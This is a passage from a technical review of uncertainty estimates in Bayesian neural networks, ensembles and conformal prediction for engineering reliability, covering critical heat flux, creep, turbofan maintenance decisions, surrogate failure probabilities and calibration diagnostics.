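| Deep Gaussian process | 6.3 | 2.0 | 62.9 | 9.8 |
| Deep Gaussian process with Biasi | 4.2 | 1.8 | 11.1 | 8.8 |

The ensemble with the Biasi formula is the most accurate model, and Furlong and colleagues prefer it for that accuracy and for its small, stable uncertainties, which they consider well calibrated. However, those uncertainties look too small. With 7,350 points, the mean error is 1.4 times the mean standard deviation, whereas for a calibrated Gaussian it would be 0.8 times. The standard deviations are thus about 1.8 times too small, and a nominal 95% interval would contain roughly three-quarters of outcomes. For the Bayesian network with the Biasi formula, the ratio is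 0.72, so its intervals are slightly too wide. Its calibration curve is also closer to the ideal line, with an area of 0.023 between them, compared with 0.077 for the ensemble.

This doesn't show that a distribution over weights gives better intervals than an ensemble. Furlong and colleagues trained the ensemble's members on squared error alone, so its standard deviation measures only their disagreement, while their Bayesian network also outputs a noise variance. An ensemble of heteroscedastic networks might be just as well calibrated while keeping the ensemble's better accuracy.

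With nine training points, the pure Bayesian network predicted about 2,250 kilowatts per square metre for almost every input. The lack of data is enough to explain this, since the deep Gaussian process did nearly the same, although a mean-field network that fails to learn from its data would also behave this way. The hybrids did far better because the formula already provides most of the information.

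The hybrid ensemble, however, became more overconfident. Its mean error of 6.1% was more than three times its standard deviation. This is probably because its members all start from the same formula and learn similar small corrections, so their predictions hardly differ even where the formula is wrong. The hybrid Bayesian networks instead gave intervals that were too wide. These results come from one set of nine measurements, and another set might change the ranking.

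### Learned noise across boiling regimes

Cazzola and colleagues included both departure from nucleate boiling and dryout. They removed data from unstable flows and from three unreliable sources, which left 22,872 measurements, and trained on 80% of them. Their inputs include the vapour content at the outlet but not the inlet conditions that Furlong and colleagues used. Because the inputs differ and the data cover a wider range of conditions, the larger errors that Cazzola and colleagues report don't mean that their networks are worse.

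The table compares heteroscedastic networks with a Bayesian version fitted by variational inference. The results are for the test set, except for the half-width of the 95% interval, which is an average relative to the prediction.

| Model | Root mean square error | Half-width of the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heteroscedastic | 10.8% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| Heteroscedastic, only the output layer retrained | 10.3% | 39.6% | 99.2% |
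| Bayesian heteroscedastic | 11.1% | 17.5% | 95.6% |

The Bayesian network has narrower intervals and coverage closer to 95%, but this may have little to do with its weights. In the loss of the heteroscedastic networks, Cazzola and colleagues gave the logarithm of the variance a weight of 0.4 and the squared error a weight of 0.6, where the usual loss weights them equally. For an example with error r, the loss is then smallest at

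σ² = (0.6 / 0.4) r² = 1.5 r².

The predicted standard deviation is therefore about 1.22 times too large by design, so a nominal 95% interval should contain about 98% of outcomes if the errors are Gaussian. If the Bayesian version used equal weights, as its coverage suggests, the change in weights alone would reduce the half-width from 20.8% to about 17%.

The Bayesian network also separates its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, whose standard deviations averaged 8.6% and 2.2%, for a total of 8.9%. The epistemic part accounts for only 6% of the variance, and leaving it out would narrow the interval by about 3%. An interval built from the epistemic part alone would be about a quarter as wide as the full one, and would contain about 37% of outcomes if the total is correct and the errors are Gaussian.

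It is also unclear what the epistemic part measures. In a variant with a separate output layer for the variance, Cazzola and colleagues reduced the weight of the prior penalty from 1 to 0.001. A much weaker penalty should normally let the data narrow the distribution over the weights, but the epistemic standard deviation was 2.4%, slightly larger than before. The new output layer may have contributed, but the width of a posterior should change more when the penalty is reduced a thousandfold.

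The learned noise did capture the change between the two kinds of boiling crisis. Vapour content at the outlet, on a scale where 0 is boiling water and 1 is pure steam, was the only input with a clear effect on the relative width of the intervals. For the Bayesian network, the relative half-width was mostly between 5% and 30% at vapour contents below 0.25, and rose to as much as 60% between 0.25 and 0.5, where the crisis changes from one kind to the other. The ordinary heteroscedastic network showed the same pattern, so the pattern does not depend on a distribution over the weights.

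When Cazzola and colleagues retrained only the output layer of an existing network, the intervals had almost the same relative width everywhere. The earlier layers had learned features for predicting the heat flux, which apparently carried little information about its variability. The few measurements outside the intervals were mostly at low heat fluxes, where the wall loses its cooling at a modest load. A reactor operator would care most about these cases, but the average coverage of 99% doesn't show that the misses are concentrated there.

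### Noise in data that have none

If a network is trained on noise-free simulations, any aleatoric uncertainty it predicts is an error, which gives a check that measured data do not allow. *Bayesian Optimized Deep Ensemble for Uncertainty Quantification of Deep Neural Networks* (Abulawi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies this check to a model for sodium-cooled fast reactors. In the large sodium pools of these reactors, hot coolant can settle above cold coolant, and safety analysts need to predict how the layers mix. Detailed flow simulations are too slow for a model of the whole reactor, so Abulawi and colleagues trained a convolutional network on such simulations to predict eddy viscosity, which describes how strongly turbulence mixes the fluid.

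Their baseline was a deep ensemble of heteroscedastic networks with hand-picked settings, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. Although the data had no noise, most of the baseline's total uncertainty was aleatoric. They then ran 20 automated searches over eight settings and combined the 20 resulting networks into a new ensemble. Its aleatoric uncertainty was close to zero, its epistemic uncertainty was more than 30% smaller than the baseline's, and its total uncertainty was about a quarter of the baseline's. When they added 5% and 10% noise to the data, the ensemble's uncertainty matched the added noise.

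The baseline's noise estimate evidently included error from its own poor fit. This supports Jiménez and colleagues' argument that model bias inflates the aleatoric estimate. An engineer who trusted the baseline would conclude that more simulations could not help, although better settings alone removed most of the uncertainty.

### Why the rankings differ

Sampling did best on creep, an ensemble was the most accurate on dryout, and variational inference came close to sampling on the composite. Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies treat noise. A network without a noise term can reach 95% coverage only if it overstates epistemic uncertainty or a multiplier widens the interval, as the factor of three did for creep. In the dryout study, only the Bayesian network had a noise term, which probably explains most of the difference in calibration. MC dropout was likewise overconfident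 on batteries when its network had no variance output.

The choice of approximation can matter more when there is less data. With 18,000 measurements of critical heat flux, the epistemic part of the uncertainty is so small that doubling it would widen the interval by only about 9%. With 140 titanium specimens or nine dryout measurements, networks that fit the data can make widely different predictions, so the approximation and the prior largely determine the interval. Sampling also takes the least computation on these small datasets.

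Network size limits which methods a study can include. Sampling 430 weights is easy, but sampling the composite's U-net took almost three days, and sampling the polycrystal's network was infeasible for the same team. Size also affects how well the data determine the weights. Variational inference was used to fit 12,000 weights to about 140 titanium specimens, whereas the composite's 1,000 training images supplied 16 million stress values. These values are far from independent, but they still constrain the network much more tightly.

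Tuning can also change how methods rank. Furlong and colleagues tried 1,000 configurations of the ensemble's network and applied the same procedure to the Bayesian one. For the Bayesian heteroscedastic network, Cazzola and colleagues considered only settings that reached 95% coverage on validation data, so good test coverage on similar data partly results from that selection. When Abulawi and colleagues changed only an ensemble's settings, its uncertainty fell by a factor of four. A difference of that size between two methods could therefore come entirely from unequal tuning effort.

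### From the laboratory to equipment in service

All these studies test on data from sources that also supplied training data. The steel specimens belong to 20 material groups, and the group is an input to the network. With random splits, nearly every test specimen shares a group with specimens in the training set. Cazzola and colleagues divided the measurements so that each source is represented in training, validation and test data. A new plant is more like a source absent from the training data. Holding out whole sources or material groups would show whether the intervals widen for unfamiliar data.

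The inputs in the creep data include the stretch and narrowing of the broken steel specimens and the strain at which the titanium ones ruptured, which nobody can measure on a working component. Accuracy and interval widths that depend on these inputs do not carry over to predictions made before failure. The longest creep life in the three datasets is 100,000 hours, about 11 years, but many power plants run for decades. Predictions for such lives are extrapolations, and none of the coverage figures tests them.

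Laboratory tests and simulations also simplify the equipment. The critical heat flux data come from single, uniformly heated tubes, whereas a reactor core contains bundles of unevenly heated fuel rods. Furlong and colleagues leave the extension to rod bundles for future work. In the simulated composite, the fibres are perfectly bonded to the matrix and nothing cracks. Converting the results to images averages the stress over about five finite elements per pixel, which lowers the sharp peaks where real damage tends to begin.

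An interval learned from a physics code describes only how far the network's predictions may be from the code's. If imperfect bonding raised the stress in a real composite by 10%, the finite element results would not include the increase, and neither would the predictions of any network trained on them. More simulations would narrow the epistemic part of the interval without reducing this error. Detecting the error requires measurements on real parts, preferably with repeated tests, because one test under each set of conditions is not enough to distinguish scatter between specimens from model error. The creep datasets have no repeated tests, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a true evaluation of the uncertainty estimates.

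## How interval errors change failure probabilities and maintenance decisions

An operator often needs the predictive distribution only for the probability that a part will fail before the next chance to replace it. This probability depends on the distribution's lower tail, where a modest error in width has a large effect. Suppose a network's prediction for a part's remaining life is Gaussian with a mean of 30 cycles, and the next chance to replace the part comes in 10 cycles. If the standard deviation is 10 cycles, the probability of failure before then is 2.3%. If it is 5 cycles, the probability is about 0.003%, some 700 times smaller.

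The table shows the results for several stated standard deviations, assuming the correct value is 10 cycles.

| Stated standard deviation (cycles) | Coverage of the 95% interval | Stated failure probability, 30 cycles left | Stated failure probability, 50 cycles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.99% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 95% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 9 | 92% | 1.3% | 0.0004% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.003% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴% |

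Understating the standard deviation by 10% barely lowers coverage, but it makes the stated failure probability too small by a factor of 1.7 for the part with 30 cycles left and by a factor of 7 for the part with 50. The understatement was larger in the dryout study, where the most accurate ensemble's standard deviations were too small by a factor of about 1.8.

### When to replace a part

*A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* (Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues, 2023) examines a simple rule for turning such a probability into a decision. The operator replaces the part once the probability of failure before the next decision reaches the cost of a planned replacement divided by the cost of a failure. If a failure costs 50 times as much as a planned replacement, the threshold is 2%. The part with 30 cycles left is due for replacement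 if the stated standard deviation is 10 cycles, but stays in service if it is 5.

The next table follows a part until the rule removes it. The correct standard deviation is again 10 cycles.

| Stated standard deviation (cycles) | Predicted life at removal (cycles) | Real probability of failure in the next 10 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 15% |
| 10 | 31 | 2% |
| 20 | 51 | 0.002% |

An operator who relies on intervals that are too narrow keeps parts in service until the risk is more than seven times the intended level. With intervals that are too wide, the operator loses about 20 cycles of use from every part, and so needs about 14% more parts if they last 200 cycles on average.

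Kamariotis and colleagues point out that the rule accounts for only one step ahead. Waiting postpones a planned replacement rather than avoiding it. If a replacement costs 1 unit and provides about 200 cycles of service, ten more cycles from the old part are worth about 0.05 units, whereas a failure adds 49 units. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while the failure probability is below roughly 0.1%. In a simulation of 2,000 components, they found that the best threshold was below the cost ratio for every ratio they tried. The interval width matters more at lower thresholds. At 0.1%, halving the stated standard deviation raises the real risk at removal to 6%, 60 times the intended risk.

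They also tested such rules on 20 simulated turbofans from C-MAPSS, assuming that a failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement. One rule removed 13 of the engines ten cycles earlier than another did, which raised the long-run cost by about 3%. Neither rule let an engine fail, but a single failure among the 20 would have raised the cost by about 45%.

The usual C-MAPSS score reflects this difference in costs only weakly. Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026), in *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, define the penalty as exp(d/10) − 1 when the prediction is too long and exp(−d/13) − 1 when it is too short, where d is the predicted life minus the actual life. A prediction 30 cycles too long scores 19, and one 30 cycles too short scores 9. They found that tuning models for both this score and accuracy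 reduced the gap between the shares of overly long and overly short predictions by about a third, with similar accuracy. But equal shares are a poor target for an operator whose failures cost 50 times as much as early removals. With a calibrated distribution, each operator can apply a threshold that fits its own costs, so the model doesn't have to be trained for one cost ratio.

Sharma suggests maintenance when the chance that a part has fewer than 10 cycles left exceeds, for example, 5%, and an extra inspection when the uncertainty exceeds 15% of the predicted life. For a part with 30 predicted cycles, a standard deviation of 13 would trigger both. If the network wrongly gave a standard deviation of 4, it would trigger neither, so the operator would also miss the inspection that might reveal the error.

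### Replacing an expensive simulation

Before a part enters service, engineers often estimate its failure probability from a physics simulation. They define a limit-state function g(x), which is positive if the part survives under the conditions x and zero or negative if it fails. For a turbine disc, x might contain the speed, the temperature and the strength of the metal, and g(x) might be the strength minus the highest stress. If f(x) is the probability density of the conditions, the failure probability is

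P = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x with g(x) ≤ 0.

The direct method draws random conditions and counts failures. To estimate a probability of one in 100,000 with a random error of 10%, it needs about 10 million runs. At an hour each, they would take more than 1,100 years of computing. Engineers therefore train a surrogate, a fast approximation of g, on a few hundred runs and use it to count failures. *A hierarchical neural hybrid method for failure probability estimation* (2019) uses an ordinary neural network as the surrogate. A Bayesian neural network or an ensemble also provides a variance, and *Accounting for Uncertainty in Machine Learning Surrogates* (2025) calls it essential to include the surrogate's own uncertainty in safety-critical work.

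For example, suppose the surrogate's predictions of g over the random conditions are Gaussian with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimated failure probability is 0.003%. If the surrogate's epistemic standard deviation is 0.5, its predictions could plausibly be too high by 1 (two standard deviations) everywhere, in which case the real probability would be 0.13%, about 43 times higher. If the epistemic standard deviation were understated as 0.1, the same calculation would give an upper limit of only 0.007%.

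Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, argues that most surrogate methods still lack the guarantees needed for certification. Their estimates approach the correct probability as the number of runs grows, but this helps little when only a few hundred runs are feasible. Bousquet would prefer an upper bound that holds with high confidence for the actual number of runs and has the same order of magnitude as the real probability. One method based on Gaussian processes comes closer to this, but needed about 200 runs on an industrial example with just two inputs, and its guarantee depends on choosing a suitable process.

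### Searching for the failure region

Only the sign of g matters for the failure probability, so the surrogate needs to be accurate mainly near the boundary between survival and failure. Active learning chooses simulation runs with this in mind. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, describe a loop common to most methods:

1. Run the simulation for a small initial set of conditions and fit the surrogate.
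2. Estimate the failure probability with the surrogate.
3. Stop if the estimate meets a criterion for convergence.
4. Otherwise, run the simulation where it should improve the boundary most, add the result to the training data and refit.

A popular way to choose the next run is to find the conditions with the smallest value of

U(x) = |μ(x)| / σ(x),

where μ(x) is the surrogate's prediction of g and σ(x) its epistemic standard deviation. If the prediction is Gaussian, a value of U = 2 means a 2.3% chance that the surrogate has the wrong sign. The original method stops when U exceeds 2 for every candidate. *Bayesian Data Integration and Model Updating in Probabilistic Digital Twins* (2026) still describes U as widely used with Gaussian processes.

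This search can miss failures if the approximation understates uncertainty between clusters of data. Suppose engineers have simulated a shaft at low and high speed, but it resonates and fails early at medium speed. Here g is the shaft's life minus the required life, and the surrogate predicts a margin of 10 cycles at medium speed. If the correct epistemic standard deviation is 20 cycles, U is 0.5 and the chance of a wrong sign is 31%. The loop will soon run the simulation there and discover the failure. If the approximation gives a standard deviation of 2 cycles, U is 5 and the chance of a wrong sign appears to be about 3 in 10 million. The loop then runs the simulation elsewhere until U exceeds 2 everywhere, and the final failure probability leaves out the resonance.

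An error of this size is realistic. In experiments by Foong and colleagues, mean-field inference and MC dropout often understated the standard deviation between clusters of data by a factor of about ten. On their naval propulsion data, choosing training points by variance clearly helped an approximate network in only one case, reducing the error of MC dropout with three hidden layers by about 10%. They were trying to improve average accuracy, not find a failure boundary.

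*Efficacy of Bayesian Neural Networks in Active Learning* (2021) reports that variational Bayesian networks work better than ensembles and MC dropout. That may be a good reason to prefer them for labelling data efficiently, but a method can beat both on average accuracy and still miss a small failure region.

A well-spread initial set of points reduces the risk. *Robust design optimization for a nonlinear system* (2026) starts with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values of each input evenly over its range, and then adds points where a Bayesian network has high epistemic uncertainty. The initial set can leave few large gaps when there are one or two inputs, but with 20 inputs, even a few hundred points leave most combinations of high and low values untested.

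Gaussian processes, or Kriging, are the standard surrogate in this field because they give a variance with each prediction. Their posterior can also be computed exactly, which avoids the approximations that cause trouble in Bayesian neural networks. Moustapha and colleagues compared 39 combinations of surrogate, sampling method, selection rule and stopping rule on 20 problems, with 2 to 100 inputs and failure probabilities from 3% down to about one in 10 million. Each combination could add up to 100 runs, plus 10 more per input, to its initial set.

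No combination was best on every problem. The most reliable ones used PC-Kriging, which adds a polynomial trend to a Gaussian process, with subset simulation and the U learning function. Plain Kriging did poorly on problems with 20 or more inputs, where its variance hardly shrank as data were added. Neural networks might do better on such problems, but the benchmark did not include them.

Moustapha and colleagues also note that waiting for U to exceed 2 everywhere has proved extremely conservative and adds many unnecessary runs. That experience comes mainly from Gaussian processes, and with an overconfident Bayesian network the same rule could stop the runs much too early.

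### Four Bayesian networks on composite fatigue

Fernández and colleagues used Bayesian neural networks to estimate failure probabilities directly from fatigue tests on three carbon-fibre laminates. They counted a laminate as failed when its microcrack density reached 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold that represents falling below a safety standard, not breaking. The failure probability was the share of a network's sampled predictions at or above this threshold. The table compares these probabilities with the share of measurements that reached the threshold.

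| Loading cycles | Observed | ABC-SS | Bayes by Backprop | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Probabilistic backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200,000 | 39% | 17% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 250,000 | 80% | 37% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| 300,000 | 58% | 63% | 48% | 97% | 100% |
| 350,000 | 90% | 82% | 78% | 98% | 100% |

An operator who removed laminates when their predicted failure probability reached 5% would remove them at 150,000 cycles with ABC-SS, before any measurement had reached the threshold. With Bayes by Backprop, the operator would remove them at 250,000 cycles, when 80% of measurements had reached the threshold, and with the other two methods at 300,000. Across all cycle counts tested, ABC-SS had a root mean square error of 15 percentage points, compared with 24 to 31 for the others.

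Fernández and colleagues attribute the difference to the flexibility of ABC-SS, but it could also come from how the methods handle measurement noise. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo predictions jump from 4% to 97% within 50,000 cycles, as one would expect if the samples represented only the average crack density and left out the scatter between measurements. In ABC-SS, the tolerance may stand in for that scatter. If so, adding a noise term to the other networks' samples could remove much of the difference. The observed shares are also noisy, since they fall from 80% to 58% between 250,000 and 300,000 cycles although cracks don't heal.

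### Why average calibration says little about rare failures

In the composite tests, failures were common enough to count. Safety cases usually concern much rarer events, and good coverage at 95% provides little evidence about those. Suppose the errors in predicted life follow Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. If both distributions have the same mean and standard deviation, their 95% intervals are almost identical, extending 1.96 standard deviations to each side. A Gaussian model would pass a test of 95% coverage. But under the t distribution, the probability of a life more than four standard deviations below the mean is 0.24%, which is 76 times what the Gaussian model gives.

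Checking the tail directly takes many trials. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Supporting a claim that at most one part in a thousand will fail therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if one part fails. Supporting a claim of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. With 21 engines, as in the turbofan test, and no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability is 13%. If each of 21 parts had the 2.3% risk from the first example, 62% of such tests would have no failures, so a test of this size could not distinguish 2.3% from 0.003%.

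The same limit affects thresholds that operators tune on past failures. Kamariotis and colleagues tuned one on 80 turbofans, with a failure costing 100 times as much as a planned replacement. The best threshold for their recurrent network was a predicted failure probability of 85%, because the network greatly overstated the risk. At that threshold, none of the 80 engines failed. At 90%, two did, which raises the total cost of replacements and failures from 80 units to 278. By the 3/n rule, even if 80 new engines ran without a failure, a failure rate of up to 3.7% would still be plausible, and at that rate failures would cost more than three times as much as planned replacements. The actual evidence is weaker still, because they chose the 85% threshold using the same 80 engines.

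## Testing and correcting the intervals before use

An interval whose width depends on a tuned dropout rate, temperature or prior needs a separate test. An engineer can compare the interval with outcomes kept out of training, results from a slower sampler, artificial data from a known network, or the posterior density. A bad interval can pass any one of these tests, so the engineer needs to know which errors each test misses.

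### Holding out a gap or a whole unit

Random test sets can hide overconfidence between clusters of data. A harder test uses the middle-third splits of Foong and colleagues. For each operating variable, such as load, the engineer sorts the data by that variable, holds out the middle third, and does all the training and tuning on the outer thirds. The engineer then compares the coverage and width of the intervals inside the gap with those at its edges. If the intervals are no wider inside the gap, good coverage there may be luck.

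The engineer has to hold out whole engines to test predictions for a new engine. Retraining 54 times, leaving out a different one of the turbofan benchmark's 54 engines each time, would give one outcome per engine and cut the standard error of a 95% coverage estimate from 4.8 percentage points, with 21 engines, to 3.0. At the benchmark's training times, this would take about 76 hours for the heteroscedastic network and 46 days for the slowest variational one.

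Wu and colleagues tested their models on a held-out operating cycle of SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. The models predict the neutron flux along an assembly from the position of the control rods, using measurements from copper wires placed in the core. In one of two control assemblies, a Gaussian process and MC dropout gave consistent predictions, and the intervals fitted the measurements closely. In the other, the two methods differed somewhat. The past cycles cover only about 100 mm of the rods' 600 mm range, and Wu and colleagues conclude that gaps in the data and extrapolation had little effect on the result. The test is therefore evidence of how the models would perform in another ordinary cycle, but it doesn't show how they would perform with the rods in the remaining 500 mm.

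### A long sampling run on a smaller model

Comparing an approximation's intervals with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can reveal the approximation's errors even where there are no outcomes to check. If the full network is too large to sample, the engineer can run the comparison on a smaller network or on only the last layer. In either case, the engineer should compare the intervals input by input, including at inputs that fall in gaps in the training data.

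*To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) compares Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with faster methods on regression models with many inputs, and shows why one cannot assume how much accuracy the faster methods lose. In simulations, mean-field inference ran 7 to 30 times faster, but its mean squared error was 3% to 90% higher. On some real datasets, it was 100 to 400 times faster and predicted about as well or better. In other cases, the error grew more than a hundredfold for a thirtyfold gain in speed.

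The sampler itself needs checking. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025), which samples only some of a network's weights, computes the convergence measure R-hat for each sampled weight. R-hat was between 1.0 and 1.1 for 95% to 99% of these weights, depending on the dataset. The paper suggests that an automated laboratory should take corrective action if more than 10% fall outside the acceptable range. Checking individual weights makes most sense when only the last layer is uncertain, because the units feeding it then have a fixed order.

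Checking the approximation against a sampler on a small network may miss errors that grow with width, and checking only the last layer misses errors in the learned features. Neither test detects a wrong likelihood, because the sampler and the approximation both use it.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration extends the earlier coverage test on artificial data to the whole distribution:

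1. Draw a network from the prior and use it to generate outcomes for the training inputs.
2. Fit the approximation to these outcomes and draw 99 networks from it.
3. Choose a test quantity, such as the predicted life of one engine. Compute it for the original network and for the 99 draws, and record the rank of the original.
4. Repeat with many new networks from the prior.

If the approximation equals the posterior, all 100 ranks are equally likely. If the posterior is Gaussian and the approximation has the right mean but half the standard deviation, the original network ranks among the lowest five about 21% of the time instead of 5%, and equally often among the highest five. A histogram of the ranks is U-shaped if the approximation is too narrow and peaks in the middle if it is too wide.

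What the test can detect depends on the choice of test quantities. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, point out that a method that ignores the data and returns the prior passes if the test quantities depend only on the weights. The original network and the 99 draws then come from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. Wide mean-field networks can fail by returning the prior in this way. To catch this failure, Modrák and colleagues recommend including quantities that also depend on the data, especially the likelihood. The original network usually fits its own data far better than random draws from the prior do, so its likelihood would rank near the top almost every time. Predictions are also better test quantities than individual weights, because they do not depend on the order of the hidden units.

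The main obstacle is the number of fits this test requires. A thousand repetitions with the turbofan benchmark's variational networks would take nine months to more than two years of computing, so this test too usually needs a smaller network. The test also cannot detect differences between the model and real engines.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, use a weaker version that checks only whether the histogram is symmetric, which tests the centre of the approximation but not its width. They ran 1,000 repetitions of a linear regression with 100 inputs. For the two weights they show, mean-field inference found the correct centre, but it overestimated the noise, and the U-shaped histograms showed that its variances were too small.

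A broad prior can generate many datasets that do not resemble engine wear. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) therefore test the method near the observed data. As *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes the procedure, one draws a network from the fitted posterior, generates new data from it, and refits the model to the observed and new data together. The ranks should again be uniform. But if the first fit is an approximation, the networks it leaves out never generate test data.

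### The importance-sampling diagnostic

The test of Yao and colleagues works on the real dataset and needs only one fit:

1. Draw S sets of weights from the approximation q.
2. For each, compute the ratio r = p(D | w) p(w) / q(w).
3. Take the largest ratios. Their number is S/5 or 3√S, whichever is smaller, so 300 for 10,000 draws.
4. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to these ratios and report its shape parameter k̂.

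A large ratio means that q gives those weights too little probability. The unknown p(D) would multiply every ratio by the same constant, so omitting it does not affect k̂. Yao and colleagues regard q as close to the posterior if k̂ is below 0.5 and as imperfect but useful if k̂ is between 0.5 and 0.7. In both cases, they recommend smoothing the largest ratios and then weighting the draws by their ratios to correct the estimates. They warn against relying on q if k̂ is above 0.7.

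If q and the posterior are Gaussians with the same mean, the theoretical value of k is one minus the smallest ratio, over all directions, of q's variance to the posterior's. In the earlier example with two sensor readings, the mean-field variance at (1, −1) is 5% of the exact one, so k is 0.95 and the approximation fails the test. The engineer cannot tell from k which intervals are wrong. At (1, 1), the same approximation gives an interval that is too wide.

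The diagnostic detected several bad fits. In the linear regression with 100 inputs, k̂ was 0.61 after careful optimisation but 4.4 when the software stopped at its default tolerance. With 7,129 features measured on 72 leukaemia samples, k̂ was 9.8. In a logistic regression, making the inputs more correlated worsened the approximation, as k̂ correctly indicated, but the score on test data improved because the outcomes became easier to predict.

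For a large network, however, the test will probably fail even if the predictions are good. Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference*, expect k to grow with the number of parameters, because it becomes harder for q to match the region that holds most of the probability. The number of draws needed for a reliable estimate grows as exp(k/(1 − k)²), so raising k from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplies it by about 320, and raising k from 0.7 to 0.9 multiplies it by about 5 × 10³⁵.

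*Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (2026) reports results for 50 simulated datasets with 5,000 candidate inputs and 500 observations. No fit trained on the ordinary evidence lower bound reached 0.7 or less, but 50% to 68% of fits did when training was adapted to importance sampling.

Some high k̂ values may also be harmless. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which estimates distances to supernovae, found the diagnostic ineffective for judging its point estimates. In a neural network, a mismatch among weights that barely affect the output would raise k̂ without affecting the interval. The diagnostic is therefore more useful for a small network or a few uncertain layers than for all 187,000 weights of the turbofan network.

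The approximation q can also pass the test while missing part of the posterior. If the posterior has two separate peaks and q covers one of them perfectly, every draw has practically the same ratio and k̂ is close to zero. Yao and colleagues suggest starting the optimisation from several widely spread points to look for other peaks. The test also needs a formula for the density q(w), so it can't be used with deep ensembles or ordinary MC dropout.

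### Scaling the variance and recalibrating the quantiles

If the intervals fail a test, the engineer can correct them without retraining the network. The simplest correction, variance scaling, multiplies every predicted standard deviation by the same factor c. On n calibration engines kept out of training, the factor with the best negative log-likelihood is given by

c² = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ².

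For the ten engines in the first scoring example, with a stated standard deviation of 10 flights, c is 1.51. Without the engine that failed 40 flights early, c is 0.87, so that one engine determines whether the intervals widen or narrow.

Quantile recalibration can also change the shape of the distribution. If 5% of calibration engines failed before the stated 1% quantile, the value at that quantile is relabelled as the 5% quantile. Wibbeke and colleagues credit Kuleshov and colleagues (2018) with an early version using isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. Quantile recalibration needs more data than fitting a single factor, particularly in the tails. With 500 calibration outcomes, only about five fall below a correct 1% quantile.

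Neither method distinguishes engines that resemble the training data from engines that don't. If the approximation makes the standard deviation ten times too small in a gap in the training data but correct elsewhere, calibration data from outside the gap will give c = 1 and leave the error uncorrected.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction gives a guarantee for any trained network, with or without a distribution over its weights. Its basic form works as follows:

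1. Train the network on one part of the data and set aside n calibration engines.
2. Compute the absolute error of the prediction for each calibration engine.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where 1 − α is the required coverage.
4. Use this error as the half-width of the interval for every new engine.

For the ten engines above, the sorted errors are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14 and 40 flights. For 80% coverage, the position in this list is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9, so the interval is the prediction ± 14 flights. For 90% coverage, it is ± 40 flights. A 95% interval would need an eleventh error, but there are only ten.

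The guarantee holds because, if the new engine is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking. It has an 82% chance (9/11) of being among the lowest nine and a 91% chance (10/11) of being among the lowest ten. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the result holds even if the network fits very badly and the sample is small. A network that fits badly gets wide intervals. *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022) also gives an upper limit on coverage, which exceeds the target by at most 2/(T + 2) if no errors are tied and half of T records are used for calibration.

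Conformal prediction needs at least 19 calibration engines to give a finite 95% interval, and at least 999 for a finite 99.9% interval, however good the network is. It therefore offers little help with the rare failures that matter most in a safety case.

The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 100 calibration records and a 95% target, coverage varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Cazzola and colleagues confirmed the predicted distribution of coverage in 10,000 trials on the critical heat flux data. To be 95% sure that coverage is at least 95%, an engineer needs at least 59 calibration engines, and with exactly 59 must set the interval width from the largest of their errors.

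### Why degrading equipment breaks the guarantee

The counting argument assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Successive windows from one engine are not exchangeable, because remaining life falls with each flight. A half-width calibrated on thousands of windows from 33 engines may therefore look precise but be wrong for the 34th.

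One solution is to treat each engine as a single data point, recording the largest error over its life and applying the four steps to those errors. The resulting interval covers a new engine's whole history with the stated probability, but it will usually be wide. With the 21 test engines of the turbofan benchmark, a 95% interval would have to use the largest error from any engine.

Whole engines may not be exchangeable either, because new routes or maintenance practices change how they wear. Operators also remove most engines before they fail, so those with complete run-to-failure records are not a typical sample.

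*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the coverage lost in such cases. Swapping a calibration engine with the new one can change the joint distribution of the errors, and the loss is at most the weighted average of these changes over the calibration engines, measured in total variation. If the engines are weighted equally and the change is 0.2 for the half that are of an older design and zero for the rest, a 95% interval still has at least about 85% coverage. Giving the older engines less weight improves the bound but leaves fewer effective calibration engines. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves a similar result for dependent data, with separate penalties for the calibration and test data. To use either result, an operator needs a limit on how different the new data are, and can rarely establish one before enough new engines have failed.

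### Coverage that fails in one regime

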